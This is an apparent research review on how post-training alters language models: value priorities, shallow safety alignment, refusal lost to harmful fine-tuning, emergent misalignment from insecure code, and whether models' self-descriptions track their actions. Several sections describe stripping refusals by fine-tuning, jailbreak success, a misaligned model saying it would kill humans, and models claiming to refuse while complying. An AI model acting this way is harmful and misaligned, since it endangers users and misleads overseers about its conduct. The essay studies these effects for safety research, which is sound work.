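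Both versions changed their advice to suit an assigned role, so this flexibility does not require instruction tuning. The researchers also asked the models to assess the criticism that prioritizing a given value can do harm, and scored the attitude of each answer from −2 to +2. Power fell from −0.67 in the base model to −1.35 in the aligned one, while universalism (concern for all people and for nature) rose from +0.15 to +0.58. Post-training seems to have strengthened a preference the base model already had.

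The results changed more when the prompt described an emergency and required an immediate choice. The table shows how much that pressure raised or lowered each value's priority relative to the other nine.

| Value | Base | Aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Power | +2.97 | +0.77 |
| Stimulation | +0.39 | −0.49 |
| Hedonism | +0.30 | −0.96 |
| Conformity | −1.34 | +0.40 |
| Universalism | −1.87 | +0.07 |

Four of the five values change sign, which looks like more than amplification, but the order of the answer options could also explain the base model's signs. The pressure prompt offers options A and B, and the study's list of scenarios always puts power, stimulation and hedonism first in their pairs and conformity and universalism second. Unless the researchers shuffled the options, a base model that tended to pick A regardless of its content would produce exactly those signs. Zhang and colleagues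 warn that the comparison covers a single model family and treat it as preliminary evidence, not a general account of what instruction tuning does.

The dilemmas measure action, in the form of advice. The criticism task measures the model's attitude to a value in the abstract, which is closer to self-description but doesn't ask the model about itself. In the study's self-description test, a model reads 40 short portraits of people and rates how well each matches its own principles. All ten aligned models gave benevolence a higher relative priority in the dilemmas than in their self-ratings, and nine gave conformity a lower one. For the Qwen pair, the researchers report only the role, criticism and pressure tests, so we can't tell whether post-training created this gap between self-rating and advice, narrowed it or left it unchanged.

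Results from other families support this warning. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, had models choose between a local custom and someone's personal preference, such as waiting for the host at a dinner in India or starting while the food is hot. Instruction tuning made Llama much more willing to allow the personal preference and Qwen slightly more so. It pushed DeepSeek and Mistral toward following the custom, Mistral most of all. Borah and colleagues suggest that some post-training rewards respect for norms and some rewards user agency, but they measured only the models' choices. At least on this trade-off, post-training shifts families in different directions, so a finding from one can't be generalized to the rest.

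### Amplification or addition

These results fit two accounts of post-training. It may mainly strengthen, weaken and redirect features the base model already has, or it may add new ones.

Most of the evidence favors amplification, at least for action. The opinion heads are the clearest case. In the Gemma crosscoder, 62,373 latents, or 85%, count as shared, and Minder and colleagues note that the chat model tends to represent shared concepts with larger activations. The 134 chat-only latents make up less than a tenth of the group that closed half the gap in output between the two models near the start of a response.

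But both methods can bias the answer. Patching compares the same 1,024 heads in both Llama models, so it tends to show a head as stronger or weaker even if that head has started to do something new. A crosscoder can have the opposite bias and show an old feature in new use as a new one. The number of new features also depends heavily on the cutoff for the scaling ratio. In the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma, Minder and colleagues counted 301 latents with ratios below 0.2, 979 below 0.4 and 2,035 below 0.6. These counts show no obvious boundary between amplified and added features.

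For self-description, addition is more plausible. A base model asked "How cautious are you?" may continue the text as any speaker who could plausibly answer, so its reply isn't reliably about the model itself. Post-training has to connect "you" with the assistant that will reply. The personal-question latent may be part of that connection, although its ratio of 0.43 suggests the base model already had some of it.

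The two kinds of change affect the outputs differently. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a base model has a leaning toward caution of strength 1. This leaning affects its advice with a weight of 1 but its self-description with a weight of only 0.2, because the word "you" is only loosely tied to the model. Post-training could then do any of the following.

| Change made by post-training | Self-description | Advice |
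|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 1 |
| Double the leaning | 0.4 | 2 |
| Connect self-description fully to the leaning | 1 | 1 |
| Do both | 2 | 2 |
| Double the leaning and add a learned statement worth 1.6 | 2 | 2 |

The outputs in the last two rows are identical. In the first of these rows, the model's self-description depends on the same leaning as its advice. In the second, most of the self-description comes from a sentence the model has learned to say, such as "I am a careful assistant", which would stay the same even if later training made the advice reckless. Only an intervention on the leaning can distinguish the two rows. Halving the leaning would reduce the advice to 1 in both, but it would reduce the self-description to 1 in the first row and only to 1.8 in the second.

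If post-training builds the connection between a model's actions and its self-description, narrow fine-tuning on actions should change self-description less in a base model than in an aligned one. Fine-tuning both versions of Gemma-2-9B on the same risky choices would test this. If the base model's self-rating changed as much as the aligned model's, the connection must have existed before post-training.

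None of these four studies runs the direct test, which would compare the internals of a base model and its aligned version on matched prompts for self-description and action. The questionnaire and dilemmas that Zhang and colleagues used could supply many of the prompts, since they measure the same ten values in self-description and in action. A researcher could give both sets to each model and then run the removal test proposed earlier for the gambling model.

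The hard part is making the self-description questions mean the same thing to both models. One option is to give both models the questions in an ordinary transcript that introduces an AI assistant, without the chat template. Another is to compare the final model with the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning, which already answers as an assistant. That would give a cleaner comparison of self-descriptions, but it would miss any changes made by supervised fine-tuning, possibly including the link between the word "you" and the model.

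## Is alignment only a change at the output?

Researchers often call alignment "shallow", which would fit the evidence that post-training mostly strengthens features the base model already had. The word can mean that alignment changes only the first few tokens of a reply, that it changes only the model's last layers, or that it is a small update that bypasses older features without removing them. Any one of these claims can be true of a model without the others being true.

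### The first few tokens

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had aligned models answer 1,000 queries and checked how highly the base model ranked each token the aligned model chose. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the aligned model's token was the base model's top choice at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. The remaining tokens mostly set the tone, like "Thank" or "However", or belonged to refusals and warnings, like "sorry" and "cannot". The two models also agreed more as the answer went on.

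Part of that agreement comes from the method. The base model always had the aligned model's preceding words as context, and once a reply opens with "Thank you for asking!", most language models will continue politely. The high agreement shows that the base model can continue an assistant's answer, but doesn't show that it would have written one on its own.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, made a similar comparison for safety. They gave base and aligned models the same harmful answers and measured, at each token, how far the two models' predictions for the next token differed. Their measure was the KL divergence,

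D = Σ p(w) log[p(w)/q(w)]

where p(w) and q(w) are the probabilities that the aligned and base models give to token w. Suppose only two tokens are possible, one that starts a refusal and one that starts an answer. If the aligned model gives the refusal 95% and the base model gives it 30%, D is 0.96. If the models later give some token 90% and 85%, D is only 0.01.

In both the Llama and Gemma families, the divergence between the aligned and base models was much higher over the first few tokens than later. When Qi and colleagues started the base Llama model's replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. They think alignment mostly changes the first few tokens because people rarely write example answers that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal, and because a model that has learned to refuse at once rarely produces a harmful opening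 for training to penalize.

How deep the change goes depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard preference training with a staged version. Averaged over three models, the staged version suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers 2.7 times as strongly as the standard version between tokens 20 and 100.

The KL divergence also compares only outputs, and a model's internal state can change a lot without changing the next token. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn partway through a reply. The model's internal state at those tokens separated harmful from harmless replies more clearly as the reply went on, and much more clearly than the state at the reply's ordinary words. So even if safety training changes only the first few tokens of a model's output, its internal state can still distinguish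 harmful replies from harmless ones much later. Because the inserted tokens are part of the chat template, this result also fits the earlier finding that many chat-only latents fire on template tokens.

### The last layers

In 2023 Jain and colleagues fine-tuned models on synthetic tasks and found localized changes in the later layers, which they called wrappers. These changes left intact most of the capabilities the models already had. If alignment worked this way, an aligned model would process a request much as its base model does and differ only in the later layers.

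Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the layers where further training weakens alignment. He used three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the aligned model, and the aligned model after further training on insecure code, which tends to make a model harmful in unrelated conversations as well. At each layer, he subtracted the base model's average activations on insecure code from the aligned model's, then projected all three models' activations onto the resulting direction. The insecure-code model's projections closely matched the aligned model's in the early layers but shifted toward the base model's from the middle layers on. Giordani concludes that the training eroded existing alignment rather than creating new behavior.

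The projection only partly supports erosion because it measures movement along a single line between the base and aligned models, so a new feature at a right angle to that line would not show up. Each layer's activations also include changes passed on from earlier layers, so drift in the later layers doesn't show that training changed those layers' weights.

An intervention can help to separate changes at the output from changes earlier in the model. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, studied six aligned models that had almost stopped refusing after fine-tuning on harmful examples. They replaced the fine-tuned model's entire residual stream at one layer with the original model's, at every token, and let the remaining fine-tuned layers finish the computation. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, refusal returned abruptly once the replacement was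 made at about layer 15. The changes in the later layers were therefore not enough on their own to prevent refusal.

The researchers then froze layers 0 to 17 and repeated the fine-tuning. Refusal disappeared anyway, and the replacement now restored it only from layer 27 or 28. The other five models also lost refusal through changes above their frozen layers. So the same change in action can come from the middle of the network or from near its end, depending on which weights training can alter. Finding a late change in one model is therefore weak evidence that alignment generally works by changing late layers.

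### A path around older features

The idea that alignment bypasses old features comes from a study of toxic language in GPT-2 medium, a small older model. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained it with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training. For a preferred reply y₊ and a rejected reply y₋, DPO minimizes

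loss = −log σ(β log[π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)] − β log[π(y₋)/π₀(y₋)])

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of the original, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the probability of y₊ relative to y₋ rises compared with the original model.

Lee and colleagues focused on the MLP layers, which process each token position separately. Each neuron i adds the vector mᵢvᵢ to the residual stream, with mᵢ = f(kᵢ·x), where x is the layer's input and f is the activation function. The vector kᵢ determines which inputs activate the neuron, and vᵢ determines what the neuron adds. In some neurons, vᵢ promotes swear words and insults.

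DPO lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208, yet the toxic neurons were nearly unchanged. Every parameter had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. Tiny changes in many earlier neurons added up to an offset in the state that reached the toxic neurons. For example, a neuron with k = (1, 0) responds to the state (0.5, 2) with k·x = 0.5. An offset of (−0.7, 0) lowers this to −0.2, so the neuron is almost silent even though k and v are unchanged. When Lee and colleagues made just seven toxic neurons easier to activate, the toxicity score went back up to 0.458.

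Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found that this explanation was incomplete. They took the original model and set the 256 most toxic neurons to the activations they had after DPO. In Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced toxicity from 0.496 to 0.488, while DPO reduced it to 0.241, so these neurons account for about 3% of the effect. Across four models, the share ranged from 2.5% to 24%.

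The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons, slightly more than half of which moved away from toxicity while the others moved toward it. Changing only the neurons that moved away from toxicity reproduced about 85% of DPO's effect in Llama and more than the full effect in GPT-2 and Mistral. It can exceed the full effect because it leaves out the neurons that moved toward toxicity. A weaker version of the bypass idea still holds, since DPO hardly changed the old weights, but it worked through the whole network and not mainly by silencing a few toxic neurons.

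These results conflict with those of Jain and colleagues, who found wrappers. Lee and colleagues conjecture that the training objective explains the difference, because preference training usually penalizes departures from the original model. Without that penalty, ordinary fine-tuning may make large changes in a few layers.

A small update isn't necessarily low-rank, and its rank also depends on the training. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, deleting the two largest singular directions of the harmful update restored refusal to between 76% and 100% in four models that had been trained briefly and only in the attention layers. After longer training of Llama-3.1-8B, the same deletion restored only about a third of the model's original refusal rate.

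### Recognizing harm without refusing

Researchers in several recent studies have examined what remains inside a model after its refusals weaken. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small Qwen2.5 models on 10,000 harmless examples of mathematics, code and general reasoning. The share of harmful requests fulfilled rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in one model and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the other. The researchers then trained one probe to recognize harmful requests and another to predict whether the model would refuse.

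*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* also used probes for harmful requests, but trained them on the original models and applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned ones. In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) measured separation as the distance between the average harmful and average harmless activations, divided by the typical distance of an activation from its own group's average. They also tried to generate text directly from intermediate layers and counted the refusals.

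| Study | Measurement | Result after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Accuracy of a new probe for harm | Stays at 0.98 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Accuracy of a new probe for the decision to refuse | Falls to that of always guessing the commoner outcome |
| *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* | Ranking of prompts by the old probe for harm (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) | 0.75 to 0.995 |
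| *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* | Accuracy of the old probe at its old cutoff | 0.50 to 0.95, and at most 0.60 in 49 of 72 tests |
| Tan and colleagues | Distance between groups relative to their spread | Falls in most layers |
| Tan and colleagues | Refusals in text generated from intermediate layers | Fall sharply |

A uniform shift in scores can produce both of the old probe's results, even though they look contradictory. Suppose three harmful prompts score 3, 4 and 5 on the probe, three harmless ones score −1, 0 and 1, and the cutoff is 2. If fine-tuning lowers every score by 4, the probe still ranks the prompts perfectly, with every harmful one above every harmless one. But every score is now below 2, so the probe classifies all six prompts as harmless and its accuracy falls to 50%. A new probe, like those of Zhu and colleagues, would learn a new cutoff and show no loss.

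The geometric measure can fall even when the two groups remain easy to separate. If the group averages are 10 apart and the spread is 1, the ratio is 10. If fine-tuning brings the averages to 4 apart with the same spread, the ratio falls to 4, but a boundary halfway between the groups still classifies nearly every prompt correctly. Counting refusals in text from intermediate layers measures refusal, not recognition, so the decline in that count agrees with what Zhu and colleagues found.

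Tan and colleagues conjecture that models become unsafe because harmful and harmless prompts are less separated. The probe results suggest instead that the separation remains but later computations use it differently. Three unaligned base models ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost as well as their aligned versions did (0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976). Qi and colleagues showed that base models nevertheless answer many harmful requests, so separation isn't enough to produce refusal. Tan and colleagues did reduce the average harmfulness score of outputs from 37.3 to 7.6 by pushing harmful inputs back across a boundary learned from the original model. But this repair would also reverse a simple shift, so it is compatible with both explanations.

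The claim that models still recognize harm also needs some qualification. A classifier that saw only the words in the prompts scored 0.83 to 0.85, so the probes may be partly detecting vocabulary. The decision probe's failure is also hard to interpret. The two Qwen models still avoided fulfilling at least about three-quarters of the harmful requests, and they had just learned to write long reasoning before answering. The decision may now form during that reasoning, where a probe on the prompt would miss it. The effect didn't appear in the Gemma, Ministral and larger Qwen models that Zhu and colleagues tried.

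Recognizing harm and refusing are partly separate even in aligned models without further fine-tuning. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed a harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's request and a refusal direction at a template token after the request. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions were most similar around layer 12 and almost perpendicular by layer 27. The different token positions probably don't explain this, because harmfulness directions from the request and from the reply still resembled each other at layer 27.

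Chua and colleagues then trained the model to use both directions together. On harmful prompts, their loss included

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where p_harm and p_ref are the cosine similarities of the model's states with the two directions and m is a target value. If m is 0.5, p_harm is 0.6 and p_ref is 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.4, so training raises the refusal component and leaves the other alone. On harmless prompts, a matching term pushed both components down. Afterward the two directions were more similar in the trained layers and those above them, and harmful requests designed to get around refusal succeeded about a fifth as often. The training also included ordinary examples of refusals, which may have contributed to the improvement. Still, the change in the directions suggests that training can strengthen a weak link between two features.

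### Shallow changes and self-description

Almost all of this evidence concerns actions. The closest example of self-description comes from Giordani, where a user offers the model a wish and the model replies that it would like to kill humans who are dangerous to it. The base model and the insecure-code model both gave this reply a much higher probability than the aligned model did. Training on insecure code therefore also changed the probability of a statement about what the model wants, but one reply can't show whether this change has the same cause as the change in actions.

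Each kind of shallow change could affect a model's self-description, its actions, or both. A change to the first few tokens could replace a one-number self-rating but affect only the opening of a long plan. If both answers were one token long, as in the test proposed earlier, the same change could replace both.

The computations behind a self-rating and a bet have probably diverged by the last layers, so a change there can more easily affect only one of them. For example, it could make the word "cautious" more likely whenever the model answers a question about itself. But a late change could also favor both cautious wording and cautious choices. An offset that bypasses older features will affect both outputs if later layers use the shifted part of the residual stream for both. The rank-1 adapter in the gambling experiment affected both self-ratings and bets.

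The split between recognizing harm and refusing offers a way to test this. Suppose someone asks a model, "Would you help with a request like this?" The answer might depend on whether the model recognizes the request as harmful, or on the same feature that makes it refuse. If it depends on recognition, fine-tuning could leave the model saying it would refuse while it complies. If it depends on the refusal feature, the model's answer and its behavior should change together.

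One result from Zhu and colleagues suggests that a model's answers can get worse even when it still recognizes harm. In the smaller Qwen model, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about safety fell from 69.1% to 57.9%, while the harm probe stayed at 0.98. However, those questions are about safety in general, not the model itself.

The removal test proposed earlier for the gambling model would also work here, with the two directions from *HARC*. Suppose removing the refusal direction made an aligned model comply with harmful requests and predict that it would comply, while its judgment of what is harmful stayed the same. Its actions and its predictions would then both depend on that direction. If only its compliance changed, its predictions would have to depend on something else, such as recognition of harm or a learned statement about being a safe assistant.

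## How can a model trained only on actions describe itself?

The gambling model from the first section described itself as risk-seeking, although its training examples contained only choices. Betley and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it behavioral self-awareness. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from the 2025 experiments in which a fine-tuned model, asked to describe its predisposition when deciding between two lotteries, answered "Risk-seeking". No training example had asked about the model or labeled an option as risky.

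This is surprising because training rewarded the model only for picking the right option. It could have learned to do that without changing anything it says about itself.

### Out-of-context reasoning

Behavioral self-awareness is a case of out-of-context reasoning, in which a model uses information implied across its training data to answer prompts unlike that data, with no examples in the prompt. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots. After training on descriptions that said a chatbot called Pangolin speaks German, a model could answer in German when prompted as Pangolin, without having seen an example of Pangolin's replies. Betley and colleagues' models did the reverse, describing their behavior after being trained on actions.

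A model sometimes has to learn a fact that no single training example states. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, call this inductive out-of-context reasoning. In their definition, the training documents and the test questions both depend on a hidden fact, but the questions take a different form from the documents, and a model can answer them well only if it has learned the fact from the documents. In one experiment, the hidden fact was that "City 50337" is Paris. The training documents gave only distances and directions from City 50337 to faraway cities, such as 16,900 km to Sydney. After training, GPT-3.5 answered questions about the city's country and food more accurately than a baseline that controlled for guessing.

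In the gambling experiment, z is the model's preference for risk, D is the set of choices, and Q is the set of questions about the model. The name "City 50337" gives the model something to attach the fact to, but the gambling data contains no name for the model or its preference. Treutlein and colleagues tested a closer parallel, in which the model predicts numbers produced by a mixture of two unnamed functions. The model did better than the baseline when asked which functions it could compute in the task.

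A model trained only on actions probably infers what its training examples have in common during fine-tuning, rather than by recalling and comparing them when questioned. To test this, Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 training examples into GPT-3.5's prompt and didn't let it reason step by step. With these prompts, GPT-3.5 did worse than the fine-tuned model on all five tasks. The ability is unreliable, though, and the fine-tuned model failed on some functions.

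### What the adapter adds

To find out what fine-tuning had stored, Wang and colleagues trained one version of Gemma 3 12B to always choose the riskier of two options and another to always choose the safer one. *Interim Research Report*, an account of earlier experiments with the same model and task, describes a dataset of 288 questions. In one question, the model must choose between posting a meme that will certainly get 100 likes and one that will get either 1,000 or none. The risky option was sometimes A and sometimes B, so learning to favor one letter would not have helped.

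Wang and colleagues compared a rank-64 LoRA adapter that changed three matrices in the MLP of every layer with one that changed only the MLP's output matrix in a single layer. For the risk task, a single-layer adapter between about layers 20 and 30 did as well on self-description questions as the all-layer adapter, with the best results near layer 22.

On the function and city tasks, the adapter on all layers almost completely failed the out-of-context questions, while the one on a single layer often succeeded. The researchers think the smaller adapter is less prone to overfitting. A large adapter has more ways to get the training answers right without learning anything that carries over to other questions.

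Wang and colleagues then measured the vector that the single-layer adapter added at each token. Because the adapter had rank 64 rather than rank 1, it could add vectors in 64 independent directions, so the vectors they measured would not necessarily share a single direction.

They took the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 of an unrelated passage about the Trafalgar campaign, which gave 40 added vectors and 780 pairs to compare. In nearly all the pairs, the cosine similarity had an absolute value close to 1, so the adapter was adding almost the same direction, or its opposite, everywhere. Absolute values don't distinguish between the two. However, the *Interim Research Report* compared vectors across a passage about poetry without taking absolute values, and the similarities were all close to 1 except at the first token.

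If the adapter works by adding one vector, a fixed vector should be able to replace it. Wang and colleagues tested vectors extracted from the adapter, as well as a vector trained from scratch on the choices with the model's weights unchanged. In the risk task, adding the trained vector only at the last token before the answer produced self-descriptions at least as accurate as the adapter's. In the earlier experiments, a vector trained at layer 22 also predicted held-out choices better than the layer-22 adapter did. One vector was therefore enough to produce both the choices and the matching self-description.

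*Why Steering Works* (2026) notes that adding a fixed vector is equivalent to changing a layer's bias, the constant that the layer adds whatever its input. The vector is the same for every prompt, so it cannot contain the answer to any particular gamble. Before it was trained on choices, the model must already have been able to tell which option is risky, understand a question about itself, and put an answer into words.

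### One vector, two kinds of answer

A simplified example shows how the same vector can change both a choice and a self-rating. It uses the meme question and the 0-to-100 risk self-rating from Bozoukov and colleagues, but the numbers that follow are invented.

Let r be the amount of risk preference in the residual stream at the last token. Suppose the model has already identified which meme is the gamble, and let s be 1 if it is B and −1 if it is A. Later layers then set the log-odds of answering B to r × s. For the self-rating, suppose the only possible answers are 20 and 80, and the log-odds of answering 80 are 1.5r. Log-odds of x correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

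The original model is slightly cautious, with r = −1. The added vector raises r by 3, to 2.

| Question | Original model | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Meme B is the gamble: probability of answering B | 27% | 88% |
| Meme A is the gamble: probability of answering B | 73% | 12% |
| Self-rating: probability of answering 80 | 18% | 95% |
| Average self-rating | 31 | 77 |

The same vector makes B more likely when B is the gamble and less likely when A is, because the model multiplies r by s, which it gets from the prompt. Attention can do this kind of multiplication. Changing the state at the last token changes which earlier tokens attention takes information from, which could give the risky option more weight. Wang and colleagues found preliminary evidence for such a mechanism in a separate experiment with backdoors, which are behaviors that a trigger in the prompt switches on.

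The self-rating doesn't need this step. A vector could change it more directly, by making certain words or numbers more likely.

### Does training find an existing concept?

Wang and colleagues multiplied the extracted vectors by the unembedding matrix, which converts the final residual stream into a score for each token, to see which words the vectors favored. For the safe version of the model, the ten highest-scoring tokens included "cautious", "cautions", "lowering" and several foreign words for reducing something. In the earlier experiments, the lowest-scoring tokens included words such as "thrill" and "exhilarating". The scores were small and almost equal, and "clarinet" was also in the top ten, so the evidence comes from how many of the words have related meanings, not from any single word.

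This fits Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, described in the first section, that fine-tuning steers the model toward a general concept it already has and uses in many tasks. The model's self-description would then change along with its choices because the circuits that produce the self-description use the same concept.

Training could favor a general concept even if the concept helps only a little on each question. The earlier experiments trained on 80% of the 288 questions, or about 230. Suppose each question pulls the vector by 0.1 along a general risk direction and by 1 along a direction specific to that question, such as one for social media. The pulls along the general direction add up to 23. If the specific directions are perpendicular to one another, their combined pull has a length of √230, or about 15, so the general direction contributes more to the final vector than all the specific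 ones together.

The vector's training also supports the hypothesis. Training on choices alone gives no reason to add a part that affects only self-description. The change in self-description therefore suggests that it depends on some of the same content as the choices, at least at the layer where the researchers added the vector. This makes it less likely that the vector is the sum of two unrelated parts, one for choices and one for self-description, which the first section described as a possibility.

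That common content could still be fairly shallow. A vector might make a model call itself cautious just by making the word "cautious" more likely in any answer, without affecting any deeper disposition. This wouldn't explain the model's choices, since those answers are the letters A and B, but the same vector could affect choices through a concept and self-descriptions through vocabulary. A numerical rating is a better test, although a vector that promotes words like "lowering" might also promote low numbers. Reversing the scale, so that 100 means completely risk-averse, would help distinguish these explanations. The safe model should then give a high rating if the vector works through the concept of caution, and a low one if it only promotes low numbers.

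The learned vectors also vary more than the hypothesis predicts. If each concept had a single direction, training should find roughly the same vector every time. In the earlier experiments, the vector trained from scratch had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the one extracted from the adapter. In the city and function tasks, Wang and colleagues found low similarity even between vectors trained the same way from different random starting points. These vectors also differed from the obvious candidate, the model's activation for the real concept, such as "London", minus its activation for the codename.

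Some of this variation may have no effect on the model. For example, two vectors of length 1 that share a component of length 0.71 and are otherwise perpendicular have a cosine similarity of 0.71², or about 0.5. Later layers might use only the shared component. The *Interim Research Report* suggests instead that many different directions can have the same effect. If that is right, a vector that changes choices need not change self-description as much. Kocielnik and colleagues found that vectors extracted from a model's own choices strongly changed its behavior but only weakly changed its self-reports.

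Researchers also disagree about whether the result involves introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* takes the steering-vector result as a sign that this kind of self-awareness comes at least partly from an introspective mechanism. Wang and colleagues' hypothesis doesn't require the model to examine its own state. In the simplified example, r affects both answers directly, and no part of the calculation checks what r is before producing the rating. The report would still be grounded in Atkinson and colleagues' sense, because it has the same cause as the choices.

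### Rank-1 adapters on three tasks

Bozoukov and colleagues tested whether these findings hold beyond gambling. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model to write insecure code, and Gemma-2-27B to play a game called Make Me Say. In the game, the model tries to get a person to say a target word, either "ring" or "spring", without saying the word itself or revealing the aim.

For each task, they compared a rank-1 adapter on one matrix of one layer with a rank-32 adapter on every layer (the paper's appendix gives the rank as 64). They also replaced the small adapter with a fixed vector. One such vector was the first principal component of the changes that the adapter made over 20 tokens, meaning the direction that accounts for most of their variation. They trained the other directly, by adjusting a vector h to minimize

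L(h) = −log P(Y₊ | X; h)

where X is a prompt, Y₊ is the completion from the training data, and P is the probability of that completion when h is added to the activations. The table shows the share of answers that the researchers classed as self-aware.

| Method | Risky choices | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 32, all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Rank 1, one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
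| Principal-component vector | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Directly trained vector | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The principal-component vector recovered 89% of the rank-1 adapter's score on insecure code, 97% on "ring" and about 95% on "spring". The directly trained vector matched or exceeded the adapter on every task. When the researchers swapped the vectors for risky choices and insecure code as a control, they got only 0.10 to 0.22, which suggests that the unswapped vectors scored well above chance.

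The rank-1 adapter did worse than the large one on both versions of the word game, which Bozoukov and colleagues attribute to the game's greater complexity. On the other two tasks it did as well or slightly better. But they report only the best layer for each task, and if they chose it using the same test questions, the rank-1 adapter's scores are probably a little too high. Because the scores on risky choices were perfect, that task also can't reveal a difference between the methods.

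A low-rank update can use only a few directions, but its effect can still be strong. The output of a LoRA adapter is multiplied by α/r, where r is the rank. The researchers set α to 256 for the rank-1 adapter and 32 for the large one, so the multiplier was 256 for the rank-1 adapter and at most 1 for the large one. The rank-1 adapter is "minimal" in its number of trained parameters, but the vector it adds may still be large.

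A more important limitation is that these scores measure only self-description. The paper says that a single vector captures "nearly all of the fine-tune's behavioral effect", but the test prompts it lists all ask the model about itself. For insecure code, they include "Do you write secure or insecure code?" and a request to rate the security of its code from 0 to 100. None asks the model to write a program. The vector could therefore make the model call its code insecure without making the code less secure.

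This is less likely for the directly trained vector, because its training made the insecure completions more probable. The principal-component vector had no such training. One could test whether either vector reproduces the trained behavior by adding it to the original model, asking for programs, and counting the vulnerabilities. Wang and colleagues provide stronger evidence on this point, because their experiments on Gemma 3 measured both choices and self-descriptions.

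The word game has a similar problem. Some of its test prompts ask which word the model wants the user to say, and one of them lists ten words, including "ring". A vector that made "ring" more likely could do well on this prompt without changing how the model plays.

### Less uniform training

A constant vector may result from very uniform training data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* argues that when all the training examples share a theme, a model can reduce its loss by representing that theme all the time. To test this, the researchers took three models trained on documents containing false facts and replaced the component of their activations along the average fine-tuning difference with its value in the original models. All three models got worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, and two got better at predicting ordinary text. The researchers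 interpret the constant difference as a form of overfitting. Broad chat training left little or no detectable trace of this kind, so the constant-vector account may not apply to ordinary post-training.

The constant vector may also partly explain why self-description changes at all. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, argue that a direction learned for some behavior need not influence the model's answers about itself. Assistants have learned stock answers, such as that they are helpful and harmless, and may give those instead. Because the adapter adds the vector to every prompt, it is at least present when the model is asked about itself. If the adapter added it only to gambles, the self-rating would have no reason to change. The experiments in the *Interim Research Report* also made stock answers less likely by omitting the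 chat format, because with it the model tended to reply that a language model has no personality.

The preference experiment by Atkinson and colleagues is harder for the constant-vector account to explain. Their model had to learn five random preferences for each of 100 characters, or 500 numbers in total. The original model may already have a general concept of risk, but it would not already associate the character Gregor Samsa with quiet washing machines. Training had to store new information and make it depend on the character's name, so strengthening one existing concept would not have been enough.

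The model's self-reports lagged far behind its choices. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that the reports became accurate once training had stored the preferences early enough in the network for existing mechanisms to put them into words. This is compatible with the idea that self-description relies on abilities the model already has. It also suggests that a new preference may take longer to become available to those abilities than a familiar concept like risk, although the two experiments used different models and tasks. Training one model on both kinds of choice and testing its self-reports at regular intervals would be a fairer comparison.

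## Is there a separate mechanism for describing oneself?

The simplest explanation of the gambling results is that fine-tuning strengthens a leaning toward risk, and the model answers questions about itself the way it answers any others, using whatever is active in the residual stream. This requires no separate mechanism for self-description. Alternatively, aligned models may have circuits for examining or reporting their own state that ordinary tasks don't use. Later training could then change those circuits without changing the behavior, or the reverse.

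### Layers and the word "you"

The most direct evidence against a separate mechanism comes from the interim report on Gemma 3 12B. The researchers asked the model 40 questions in four sets. Two sets asked it to choose between options, one in the training format and one in a new format. The third asked about its attitude to risk, and the fourth asked similar questions without the word "you". The researchers added the learned vector at each of the model's 48 layers in turn, at strengths from 0.001 to 2.048 in both directions, and measured how much this changed the risky answer's score relative to the safe answer's.

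The vector worked at roughly the same layers for all four sets. It may have worked at slightly later layers for the questions about the model, but the same was true of the questions without "you" and the choices in the new format, so the difference could just reflect the training format. Removing "you" changed little. The researchers concluded that self-awareness and choices don't seem to rely on different MLP layers.

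However, this test can't separate two circuits at the same depth. A vector added to the residual stream takes effect if it arrives before the components that use it, so the test shows roughly where those components are, but not which ones. If one group in layers 25 to 30 produced bets and another group in the same layers produced self-ratings, their profiles would look the same.

A reader who replied to the report raised a different objection: fine-tuning might change both the tendency and the model's awareness of it, with the vector carrying the two in different amounts. For example, the vector could be (2, 0.5), with tendency first and awareness second. Adding it would then change bets a lot and self-descriptions a little. This fits the measurements, in which answers to both sets of attitude questions shifted less than both sets of choices. The reader also doubted that removing "you" made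 the questions less personal, since "Which is better, safety or risk?" asks for a preference almost as directly as "Which do you prefer?"

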